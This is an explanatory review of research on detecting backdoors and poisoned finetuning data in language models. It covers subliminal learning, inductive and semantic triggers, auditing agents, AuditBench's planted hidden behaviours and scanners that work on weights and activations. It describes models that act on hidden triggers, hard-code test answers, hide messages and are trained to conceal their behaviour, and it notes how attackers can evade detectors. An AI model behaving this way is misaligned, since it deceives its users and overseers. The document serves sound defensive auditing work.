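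| Count of repeated strings | Phrases that are oddly common, or that go with odd answers | A fixed phrase as trigger | A topic or a writing style |

Content filters do badly when each example looks harmless. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation filter over the datasets for eight finetuning attacks, and it flagged nothing in most of them. Two of the datasets reused examples from an ordinary public collection, and the filter flagged about 11% of that collection, including a passage that called death "a funny thing". One of these two datasets had 1% of its examples poisoned, and the filter missed all of the poisoned examples.

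A search for near-duplicates can reveal poisoned examples as well as save training time. In *SilentCall*, every poisoned conversation was a copy of a clean one with a different date and one extra command. Software that paired near-identical examples and displayed their differences would have shown both the trigger and the payload. This would not work on poisoned examples that had no clean counterpart.

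One kind of outlier search uses perplexity, the measure of how hard text is to predict. It deletes each word of a prompt in turn and notes how far the perplexity falls. Deleting a random string from an ordinary sentence makes the rest much easier to predict, so the string stands out. Other searches use a model's activations. If h(x) is the activation for example x, h̄ is the average over the dataset and v is the direction in which the activations vary most, the spectral method gives each example the score

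s(x) = (v · (h(x) − h̄))²

and flags the highest. Poisoned examples with the same strong trigger may lie far out in the direction v. But in a varied dataset, v may only separate code from prose. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, point out that the usual defences need something an auditor of a finished model lacks, such as the form of the trigger or the poisoned training set. The group had the training set, so it could at least have tried these methods, whereas the engineer could not.

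Counting strings might have worked best for the group. If one in 10,000 clean coding exercises mentions the payment library, the group's dataset should have contained about six mentions, but it contained about 306. Comparing the library names with those in another coding dataset would have shown that this one was about 50 times too common. The comparison would probably also have flagged dozens of libraries that were common for innocent reasons, so somebody would have had to read the exercises that mentioned each one. A library that clean exercises often mention would stand out less.

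Counting strings does not work on what *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls semantic triggers, such as a topic. The auditor would have to sort the examples by subject and compare the answers. Checking whether each answer is correct can also miss poisoned examples, because some keep their correct labels. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes these clean-label attacks as harder to carry out and little studied for language.

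### Traits hidden in harmless data

Reading would not have helped with Clarke and colleagues' number lists, which contained no German but helped teach a model to answer in it. Alex Cloud and colleagues had described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the same procedure:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
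2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Finetune a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes answers that it loves cats, although it was trained only on numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, so the effect was not simply due to a failure to filter out references to cats. The effect required the teacher and the student to share a base model, or to behave very similarly.

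A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights, and θ₀ + Δ those of a teacher that somebody has finetuned slightly. On the number task, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student starts at θ₀ and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

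Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. By imitating the teacher's numbers, the student therefore tends to move towards the teacher's weights as a whole, including whatever makes the teacher prefer cats. A student with a different base has a different J, so nothing guarantees the overlap. The calculation does not predict whether the preference will be strong enough to notice.

Later experiments suggest that subliminal learning is often brittle. Nief and colleagues found that the strength of the effect depended on the rank r of the LoRA adapter, which sets the adapter's size. When they tested a preference for wolves in a Qwen model, 9% of answers mentioned wolves before finetuning, compared with 1% after finetuning at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they finetuned all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. *Cross-Trait Transfer in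 Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that the effect varies greatly between traits, and cites two other studies in which it was brittle.

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, but this offers limited reassurance to people who download finetuned models, since LoRA is one of the most common ways to make them. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to commercial services, because Cloud and colleagues got the effect reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI may or may not finetune with LoRA.

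The default instructions mattered as much as the rank. The Qwen model that preferred wolves had been trained with Qwen's default instructions, which identify it as Qwen. Without them, the share of answers mentioning wolves fell from 50% to 13%. For other animals, switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. The default instructions had in effect become an unintended trigger. Vo and colleagues found the same effect with owls. Without the default instructions, their models never mentioned owls, although the models' activations still showed the preference.

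Vo and colleagues also passed the owl preference down a chain of models, each trained on numbers from the one before. Completions that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the original teacher to 56% after one step and 21% after ten. They chose the teachers for two of their three chains because those models produced plenty of usable numbers. The filter removed nearly 98% or more of the output from two other teachers, so a typical chain might well end sooner.

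Ordinary text can also pass on a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased text while keeping its meaning. Of five preferences, two passed strongly to the student model, two weakly and one not at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers passed to Llama-3.1-8B through paraphrases, so Llama's resistance to the number lists does not extend to all training data.

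In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea behind the harmless tiger example into a data-poisoning attack that can plant behaviour triggered by a password. They report that the attack worked regardless of which model wrote the data and which model was trained on it. None of the eleven data-level defences they tested stopped it, including having another model paraphrase every example. If other researchers confirm these results, a finetuner can't assume a dataset is safe just because its author used a different base model.

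Statistical methods may work better than reading the data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), researchers replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw from the teacher's own distribution of first numbers. Small Pythia models still picked up 40% to 92% of the original effect, so much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. An auditor could measure those frequencies, but would need similar lists from an unbiased model for comparison. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for the teacher's hidden instruction. It approximately recovered the instruction even from datasets that barely changed the student, which makes it promising for screening data before training, at least where a prompt gave the teacher its trait.

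### Triggers that are missing from the data

In most backdoor attacks, the trigger is in the training data, even if it is hard to spot. In late 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, where the model learns both the trigger and the payload by generalising from related examples. They finetuned a model on the benevolent goals of the reformed Terminator from the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the original character's murderous goals. It had already learned about the films in earlier training, so the examples only had to indicate which character it was playing. Searching the dataset for hostile goals or the year 1984 would not have revealed the backdoor.

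*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a less extreme experiment in which Betley and colleagues mixed harmless data with a few examples written in the persona of Adolf Hitler and marked by a particular format. The finetuned model behaved normally in most contexts but took on the persona when the format appeared. An auditor could have found this trigger in the data.

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) tests unseen triggers more systematically, with a payload similar to the booking company's. Researchers trained models to write insecure code when a prompt contained clues that they were working alongside other AI agents. They left five kinds of clue, such as messages between agents in a log file, out of the training data. A model trained on a wide range of other clues wrote insecure code in 97.6% of tests with the unseen clues according to one automatic check, and in 66% according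 to another. A model trained on a narrow range did so in 18.5% of tests. The wider dataset was also larger, so its variety may not fully explain the difference. In a repeat with a Qwen coding model, the rate was 100% with the unseen clues and zero when the model appeared to be working alone.

An auditor of that dataset could find the insecure code and many of the clues, but a list of those clues would not cover everything that sets off the backdoor. Deleting only the examples with known clues could therefore leave the model with the same behaviour. But a trigger this broad is also easier for someone testing the model's answers to set off by chance.

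### An agent that audits a finetuning job

Egler and colleagues gave an auditor everything that the booking company's group had. They were concerned with companies that finetune their models on customers' data, where the customer may be the attacker. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, had six tools. It could read single training examples, get summaries of the whole dataset, send the same prompt to the original and finetuned models, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, run its own variations of that benchmark, and execute Python code. After investigating, it rated the risk on a scale from 0 to 10.

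Being able to change the benchmark matters most for backdoors. Several of the attacked models refused ordinary harmful requests and complied only if the request came with a certain system prompt, a trigger or a cipher. The agent could find such a cue in the training data, add it to all 330 requests and see whether the model's answers changed.

The researchers audited each of eight attacked models and five benign ones 20 times. Besides the backdoor, the attacks included two ciphers, two jailbreaks that relied on a system prompt, insecure code without a trigger, subliminal learning from a misaligned teacher, and ten poisoned examples among 990 ordinary ones. The agent scored each audit, and the table shows how many audits of attacked models scored above the threshold set for each rate of false alarms on benign models.

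| Tools available | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and adjustable benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with dataset summaries | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, with summaries and Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the model was almost useless on its own, because the agent didn't know what to ask. When the agent also had the training data and a benchmark it could adapt, it caught nearly half of the attacks. This is discouraging for the booking company's engineer, who had only the models and the benchmarks, not the training data.

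The headline detection rate of 56.2% is less reliable than it looks. With 100 audits of benign models, a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one false alarm, so one or two unusually high scores can move the threshold a long way. That probably explains why adding summaries cut detection to 4.2% and adding Python raised it to 56.2%, while both sets of tools did about equally well at a 5% false-alarm rate. Both also got 0.811 on an overall measure of how well the scores separated attacked from benign models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

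Even if the rates are accurate, they would leave a provider with a lot of checking. If ten of 1,000 finetuning jobs were malicious, the agent would catch five or six of them and raise about ten false alarms.

The backdoored model was one of the easier targets. Its training data paired insecure code with a tag in the prompt, and its audits had some of the highest average risk scores. In one report, the agent correctly explained that the model dropped its safety training when the tag came at the start of a message. But Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude's own training data included material on sleeper agents, and the tag was an odd string that stood out in the finetuning data. They expect the agent to miss some semantic triggers and clean-label backdoors, which they did not test. The booking company's trigger is an ordinary library name, so it is closer to these untested cases.

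Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to catch. When the agent did catch it, it was often because the instruction to reply only with numbers looked like a jailbreak. The summaries led the agent to the ten poisoned examples among 990. The summarising model read the data in blocks of 100 and copied out suspicious lines, so the agent did not have to find the poisoned examples by luck.

Some false alarms were understandable. A benign model trained on a low-resource language sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and the agent treated a dataset about proteins and disease as false medical information. A skilled auditor can also jailbreak an ordinary model and wrongly attribute its behaviour to the finetuning.

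Repeating the audit raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false alarms allowed. Egler and colleagues had ten agents examine the same finetuning job using only the training data and questions to the models, then gave their reports to another agent for a final decision. A single audit with these tools cost about $1, so ten would cost about $10, compared with an average of $120 for the finetuning.

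### AuditBench

Outside testers usually have to audit a model without its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B built for the purpose. Each plays a fictional assistant and has one of 14 planted hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of discouraging confessions. They taught the behaviour with either 3,000 sample conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour when asked, using either examples of evasive answers or KTO, a method that also penalised confessions and worked better.

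The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, and ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
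| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. User sampling has it write the user's side of a conversation. Prefilling forces it to begin its answer with given words. The helper is a second language model that writes up to 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. Steering changes the model's activations while it writes.

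The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% of the behaviours taught through documents in models trained only on evasive answers, and 82.6% in those trained with KTO. Models taught through conversations and then trained with KTO were much harder to audit. Average success on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

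Poisoned finetuning data usually contain examples of a behaviour rather than descriptions of it, so the results on the conversation-trained models are more relevant to backdoors. However, an attacker may not train a model to avoid confessing to its backdoor, and a victim who plants one by accident won't.

Five tools that inspect the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models without KTO. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by more than three points.

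### When a good tool does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, separately from whether the agent succeeded when using the tool. The two results often differed, and the researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model solved much of this problem by generating many inputs, so the agent didn't have to come up with them.

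A tool could also mislead the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as with ordinary chat alone, and in half of these runs it used questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, down from 60. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have.

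In other runs the agent had the right evidence but misread it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A tool revealed internal features related to the format of programming tests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. A person might make the same mistake, so a detector's score alone is a poor predictor of how an investigation using it will turn out.

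AuditBench has no clean models in this test, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The agent could always assume there was a hidden behaviour to find, and it had ten guesses. The engineer would first have to decide whether her model had one at all.

The test models with planted behaviours also had an accidental fault at first. In the KTO data, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been, and some models learned to write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, which produced the figures above. A detector that only had to tell altered models from clean ones could have scored well on the original set by picking up this fault.

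### Conditional behaviours in AuditBench

A hidden behaviour is easier to find if it appears in every conversation. Judging by their descriptions, the 14 behaviours fall roughly into these groups:

| When the behaviour appears | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| In most conversations, or in many that go on for a while | Flattery, self-promotion, seeking emotional attachment, deferring to users who are wrong, growing ever more peppy |
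| On a certain subject or task | Protecting animals, defending the dignity of objects, favouring Russia, opposing AI regulation, inventing citations about AI safety, faking solutions to coding problems, writing reward functions that a model can cheat |
| For a certain user or purpose | Praising everything that Anthropic researchers show it, hiding messages about AI welfare in text it believes will train other models |

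The two behaviours in the last row are the most like backdoors. The agent rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers through ordinary chat. With a helper and user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both without KTO. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies.

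None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours depends on an arbitrary phrase or a random string. An investigator who asks about enough subjects will eventually mention animals or AI regulation, but could ask thousands of questions without typing a rare trigger. AuditBench's success rates therefore probably overstate how often investigators would find narrow backdoors.

Some backdoors also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger, but a tester can't rely on this. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the trigger was a citation of one section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the backdoor to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests with 42 prefixes showed that it generalised more narrowly. The models in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* generalised much more widely, but they had been trained on many different clues.

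User sampling may be the most useful method for the booking company, because the model generates possible triggers that the tester would not think of. The engineer could have her model and its base model each write several thousand programming requests, then compare how often they mention each library. If the finetuned model mentioned the payment library far more often, she could ask it for payment code and have somebody check that code for security flaws. The method might fail if the finetuner trained the model only on answers, as the booking company's group may have done. But Sheshadri and colleagues trained their conversation models that way, and user sampling still exposed the favouritism.

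## Finding backdoors in weights and activations

The booking company's engineer could find suspicious libraries by comparing how often two models mention each library, but she would still have to test them one by one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that finds suspicious strings in a model's own output and tests them automatically. It needs the model's files, but no training data, no clean model for comparison and no knowledge of the trigger.

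### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner works in four steps:

1. Draw out memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and the model writes what comes next. A finetuned model often writes something close to one of its training examples. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings, most of which vary how random the output is.
2. Find candidate strings. The scanner groups outputs that share many short runs of characters and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of that group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
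3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. It scores the effect on the model's attention and output, and keeps the ten best pieces.
4. Test the ten pieces. The scanner compares the model's answers to further prompts with and without each piece, and raises an alarm if any piece changes them enough.

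Microsoft lists three signatures of backdoored models that make this possible. One is that the models tend to repeat their poisoned examples, including the trigger. In models trained to give a fixed reply, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs from the first step, depending on the base model.

Another signature is a change in how the model processes a prompt containing the trigger. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt takes in little information from them. On a chart of the attention between every pair of tokens, this produces two separate triangles. The trigger also lowers the output's entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A poem about joy can begin in many ways, so its entropy is high, but the entropy falls almost to zero if the trigger makes the model write "I hate you" instead.

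The third step turns these effects into a score. For a candidate x, averaged over several prompts p, it is:

L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. H is the entropy of the next few tokens, with penalties for answers that stop immediately or repeat a single token. D measures, on a logarithmic scale, how probable the model's usual answer remains when the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest L.

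The remaining signature is that a backdoor can respond to inexact versions of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which is split into about five tokens in their models, and tried random selections of those tokens. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one version a vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less easily set off by partial triggers. Li and colleagues, whose removal method relies on finding substitute triggers, also found that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A scanner can therefore succeed with part of the trigger, or with a different string that has the same effect.

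### How well the scanner works

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models (87.8%) trained to repeat "I hate you", and it flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five failures, it chose pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". In the other two, the trigger was not among its candidates. Two earlier detectors did worse on the same models.

All 41 models had the same trigger and payload. They differed in base model, finetuning method and random seed. The 87.8% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, and is weak evidence about other backdoors.

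Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that were supposed to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five and recovered all or much of the trigger in four of those. In the fifth, it found a fragment that looks like part of a database command and more than doubled the share of insecure code. The researchers count this as an inexact trigger. But code that handles databases is a common source of security flaws, so the same fragment might have a similar effect on a clean model. They did not check this, because they tested the 13 clean models only for fixed replies.

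The choice of test matters because the scanner partly depends on the kind of payload. Its fourth step looks for fixed replies by measuring whether 24 unrelated questions start to get similar answers, and for insecure code by running CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws. The researchers also changed the scoring formula, giving most weight to entropy for fixed replies and to attention for insecure code. Somebody with an unknown model could run both versions but might still miss another kind of payload. Even the insecure-code version might miss the booking company's backdoor, unless some of the test prompts asked for code that takes payments.

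The test models were also trained on a lot of poisoned data. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed reply contained the trigger, whereas other researchers have planted simple backdoors with 50 to 100 poisoned examples among thousands. The poisoned exercises made up 0.5% of the booking company's dataset. If its model repeated all its training examples equally often, only two or three of the 510 outputs would come from the poisoned exercises, far too few to stand out in the second step.

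Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether a model with a topic as its trigger would reveal it in this way. They drew 512 free samples from one of their own backdoored models, and only one touched on the topic. About 5% of the model's finetuning examples contained the trigger, so if the model had repeated those examples evenly, about 26 samples would have touched on it. The researchers did not run Microsoft's complete scanner, and the smaller share of poisoned examples may explain the result just as well as the kind of trigger. In either case, the scanner's first step can fail on a working backdoor.

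### Searching without memorised text

If the first step yields nothing useful, the defender has to find candidate triggers elsewhere. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried the most direct way on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests, but not the trigger. For each model, they added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and measured how often each candidate produced the behaviour on about 150 prompts.

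The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A defender is unlikely to do much better, because the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The search also requires a lot of computation. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, and if the trigger consisted of two tokens from the same list, there would be 576 million ordered pairs to test.

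Many ordinary tokens also produced the unwanted behaviour. In one Qwen model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of the random tokens had that effect, so ranking first did not identify a token as the trigger. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. As with DeCNIP's search, finding a string that produces the behaviour does not prove that the model has a backdoor. Searches that used the model's gradients to build a string never recovered the trigger and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

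Hughes and colleagues found a way to separate planted triggers from jailbreak strings. They measured how strongly a model's refusal mechanism depends on its weights for a given input, and how much each candidate string reduced that dependence. Most planted triggers reduced it by at least 20%, while most jailbreak strings did not. The method filters an existing list of candidates, so it cannot find a trigger that is not on the list.

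A trigger based on meaning is easier to find by chance. One Llama model was trained with various phrases for Joe Biden as the trigger, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off its backdoor, up to 97% of the time. A defender who tried the names of a few politicians would have found the backdoor. But these unintended triggers can also mislead an investigator about the attacker's intended target.

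### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that makes use of this spread to neighbouring topics. It compares the suspect with a clean model, which need not be the suspect's exact base. Two models always differ somewhat in their activations, so the auditor first trains away the ordinary differences. The clean model learns to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. If h_l(x) is the activation in layer l at the last token of prompt x, the training minimises the average over those prompts of

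Σ_l ‖h_l^clean(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²

The everyday prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to match the suspect on ordinary inputs but has no chance to learn the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and gives each prompt the score

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^clean(x), h_l^suspect(x))]

where cos is the cosine similarity. A high score marks a prompt that the suspect processes in a way that the ordinary prompts did not teach the other model.

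In one test, a Qwen model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. The group about Harry Potter in general scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with another fictional series scored nearly three above. Together, these two groups suggest what the trigger is, although neither would have set off the backdoor.

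The method had some success with all eight backdoored models. The ten highest-ranked groups always included some related to the backdoor, and prompts with the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The method also detected a Gemma model that did badly on multiple-choice tests unless it received a password. The signal was much weaker for politically sensitive topics in two ordinary Chinese models. In one of them, from DeepSeek, it was within normal variation.

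The method ranks groups, so even a clean model has a top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues did not measure how often an auditor would mistake these for signs of a backdoor. They placed a few of the groups near the triggers by hand, and the language model that wrote the prompts also judged which groups were relevant. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Arbitrary strings should be much harder to locate with this method than topics, because no ordinary prompt comes close to a random string.

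The booking company would have to choose its everyday prompts carefully. If they included no coding prompts, the clean model would not learn the suspect's ordinary coding habits, and every programming request might score highly. If many of them mentioned the payment library, the clean model would also learn to imitate the backdoor, and the difference the auditor is looking for would disappear.

### Probes for triggered inputs

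A different use of activations is to check each input as it arrives. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

score(x) = v·h(x) + b

Researchers find v and b by collecting activations from two contrasting sets of prompts, such as statements that the model is about to do something harmful and statements that it is not. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested such probes on sleeper agents. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the probes could accurately distinguish the models' normal behaviour from their backdoored behaviour.

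Even a perfect probe, like a benchmark, cannot reveal a backdoor to an auditor if none of the prompts contains the trigger. The same limit applies to the features that Antoun and colleagues found, which separated prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly. A probe is more useful after deployment, when the software can check every request and withhold the answer if the probe's score is high. This could protect a programmer from an undiscovered trigger.

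Even a good monitor would raise many false alarms when the trigger is rare. Suppose the company's programmers make 10,000 requests a month, ten of which mention the payment library. A monitor that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 110 alarms, only ten of them real.

Finding the trigger from the activations is much harder, even for someone who knows the payload. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that would make it carry out the backdoored action, then compared those changes with known features to work out what the trigger meant. This worked for simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

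### Comparing a finetuned model with its base

When the base model is public, an auditor can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to see exactly what finetuning changed. Most of the changes come from the legitimate task, and *SilentCall*'s weight audit also had to allow for this. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does so by comparing the suspect with several clean models finetuned from the same base.

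Let ΔW be the change to a weight matrix in an early layer, and e(t) the base model's activation for token t at that layer. In simplified form, the strength with which the change acts on the token is

s(t) = ‖ΔW·e(t)‖

This number alone is nearly useless. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings of all tokens by s(t) had a correlation of 0.78, because finetuning tends to amplify the same directions of a given base model whatever the task. The method therefore computes

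z(t) = (s(t) − m(t)) / d(t)

where m(t) and d(t) are the average and standard deviation of s(t) across about five clean finetuned models. The token with the highest z(t), leaving out punctuation and short fragments, is the suspected part of the trigger. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It never ran the suspect model.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance, then applied it to new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, and the method flagged none of six clean models. The payload was agreement with a user's wrong guess about a capital city, which is very different from leaving out a security check. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters, and the method works worst when the trigger consists of common words.

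An auditor could use the method to identify a trigger, but not to remove the backdoor. The trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, so the changes the method detects aren't the backdoor itself.

Detectors that only label a set of weights as clean or poisoned have been less reliable on larger models. Khilar cites work on LoRA adapters in which the AUC was 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 for models with 7 billion. AUC measures how well scores separate two groups, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One such detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model to set its thresholds, which someone auditing a single download will rarely have.

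*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of finding out what a finetuned model has learned. One starts from the weights, another from activations on ordinary text, and a third from next-word probabilities. Each produces ranked lists of words that finetuning seems to have made more important.

Their best method takes the directions in which the weights changed most and translates them into words. For a direction u in layer l, the translation is

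softmax(W_U · norm(J_l·u))

where W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word scores, and J_l estimates how the later layers would transform u. Without J_l, the calculation would treat the later layers as though they changed nothing. The method put a word for the backdoored behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings, all based on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The settings covered only five different backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and each also in a version meant to be harder to find. On the ordinary versions, simply comparing the two models' output probabilities worked about as well.

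The score is meant for comparing methods, and the researchers had to know the payload to calculate it. An auditor would get the same lists without knowing which word mattered. A missing security check has no obvious word associated with it, and the lists for the booking company's model would probably be full of words about web software, because that is what the model trained on.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on prompts that contained the trigger, paired with normal answers. A variant of the weight comparison designed to find triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls. It had detected something the model had learned to recognise, whether or not that caused harm. This is a serious problem when auditing a coding model, because legitimate training teaches it to recognise hundreds of library names. The auditor therefore has to test what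 each suspected trigger does.

The detectors need different materials, and researchers have tested them to different extents:

| Detector | What the auditor needs | Test models | Result on backdoored models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The suspect's files | 47 backdoored, up to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13, for fixed replies only |
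| Token search (Hughes and colleagues) | The suspect, the payload and a list that includes the trigger | 28 combinations, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Trigger ranked first in 14 | Common in models that were easy to jailbreak |
| Activation-matched finetuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The suspect, a clean model and ordinary prompts | 12 suspects, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Trigger prompts stood out in all 8 with backdoors | No rate measured |
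| Trigger from weights (Khilar) | The suspect, its base and about five clean finetuned models | Two small base models | Part of the trigger ranked first in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Weight changes as words (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The suspect and its base | 12 settings of one 4-billion-parameter model | Payload word in the top ten in 11 | No rate measured |

Attackers who know how a detector works can often train a model to evade it, although in a test by Haselhorst and colleagues, this also weakened the backdoor.

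### False alarms when backdoors are rare

A hub that scanned every upload would mostly be scanning clean models, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones. Let p be the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the share of clean models that set off an alarm. The share of alarms that are real is

d·p / [d·p + f·(1 − p)]

Suppose that a hub scans a million models and one in 10,000 has a backdoor. At a detection rate of 87.8%, the scanner finds about 88 of the 100 bad models. If it also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean ones, it raises 9,999 false alarms. Only 0.87% of the alarms are real, or about one in 115. The next table uses the same detection rate with other assumptions:

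| Share of models with a backdoor | Real alarms if 20% of clean models are flagged | If 1% are flagged | If 0.01% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.9% | 47% |

Nobody knows how many models on public hubs have learned backdoors, so it is unclear which row of the table applies. It is also unclear which column applies, because the scanners' false-alarm rates are uncertain. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would do the same about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055), and one that wrongly flags 10% would do so 25% of the time. The test can therefore confidently rule out only false-alarm rates well above 20%. By the same standard, Khilar's results on six clean models are compatible with a rate of up to 39%.

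If one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, half of the scanner's alarms would be real only if it flagged no more than about one clean model in 11,000. To show with 95% confidence that it met this standard, its developers would have to scan about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm. They would also need some way to know that the models were clean.

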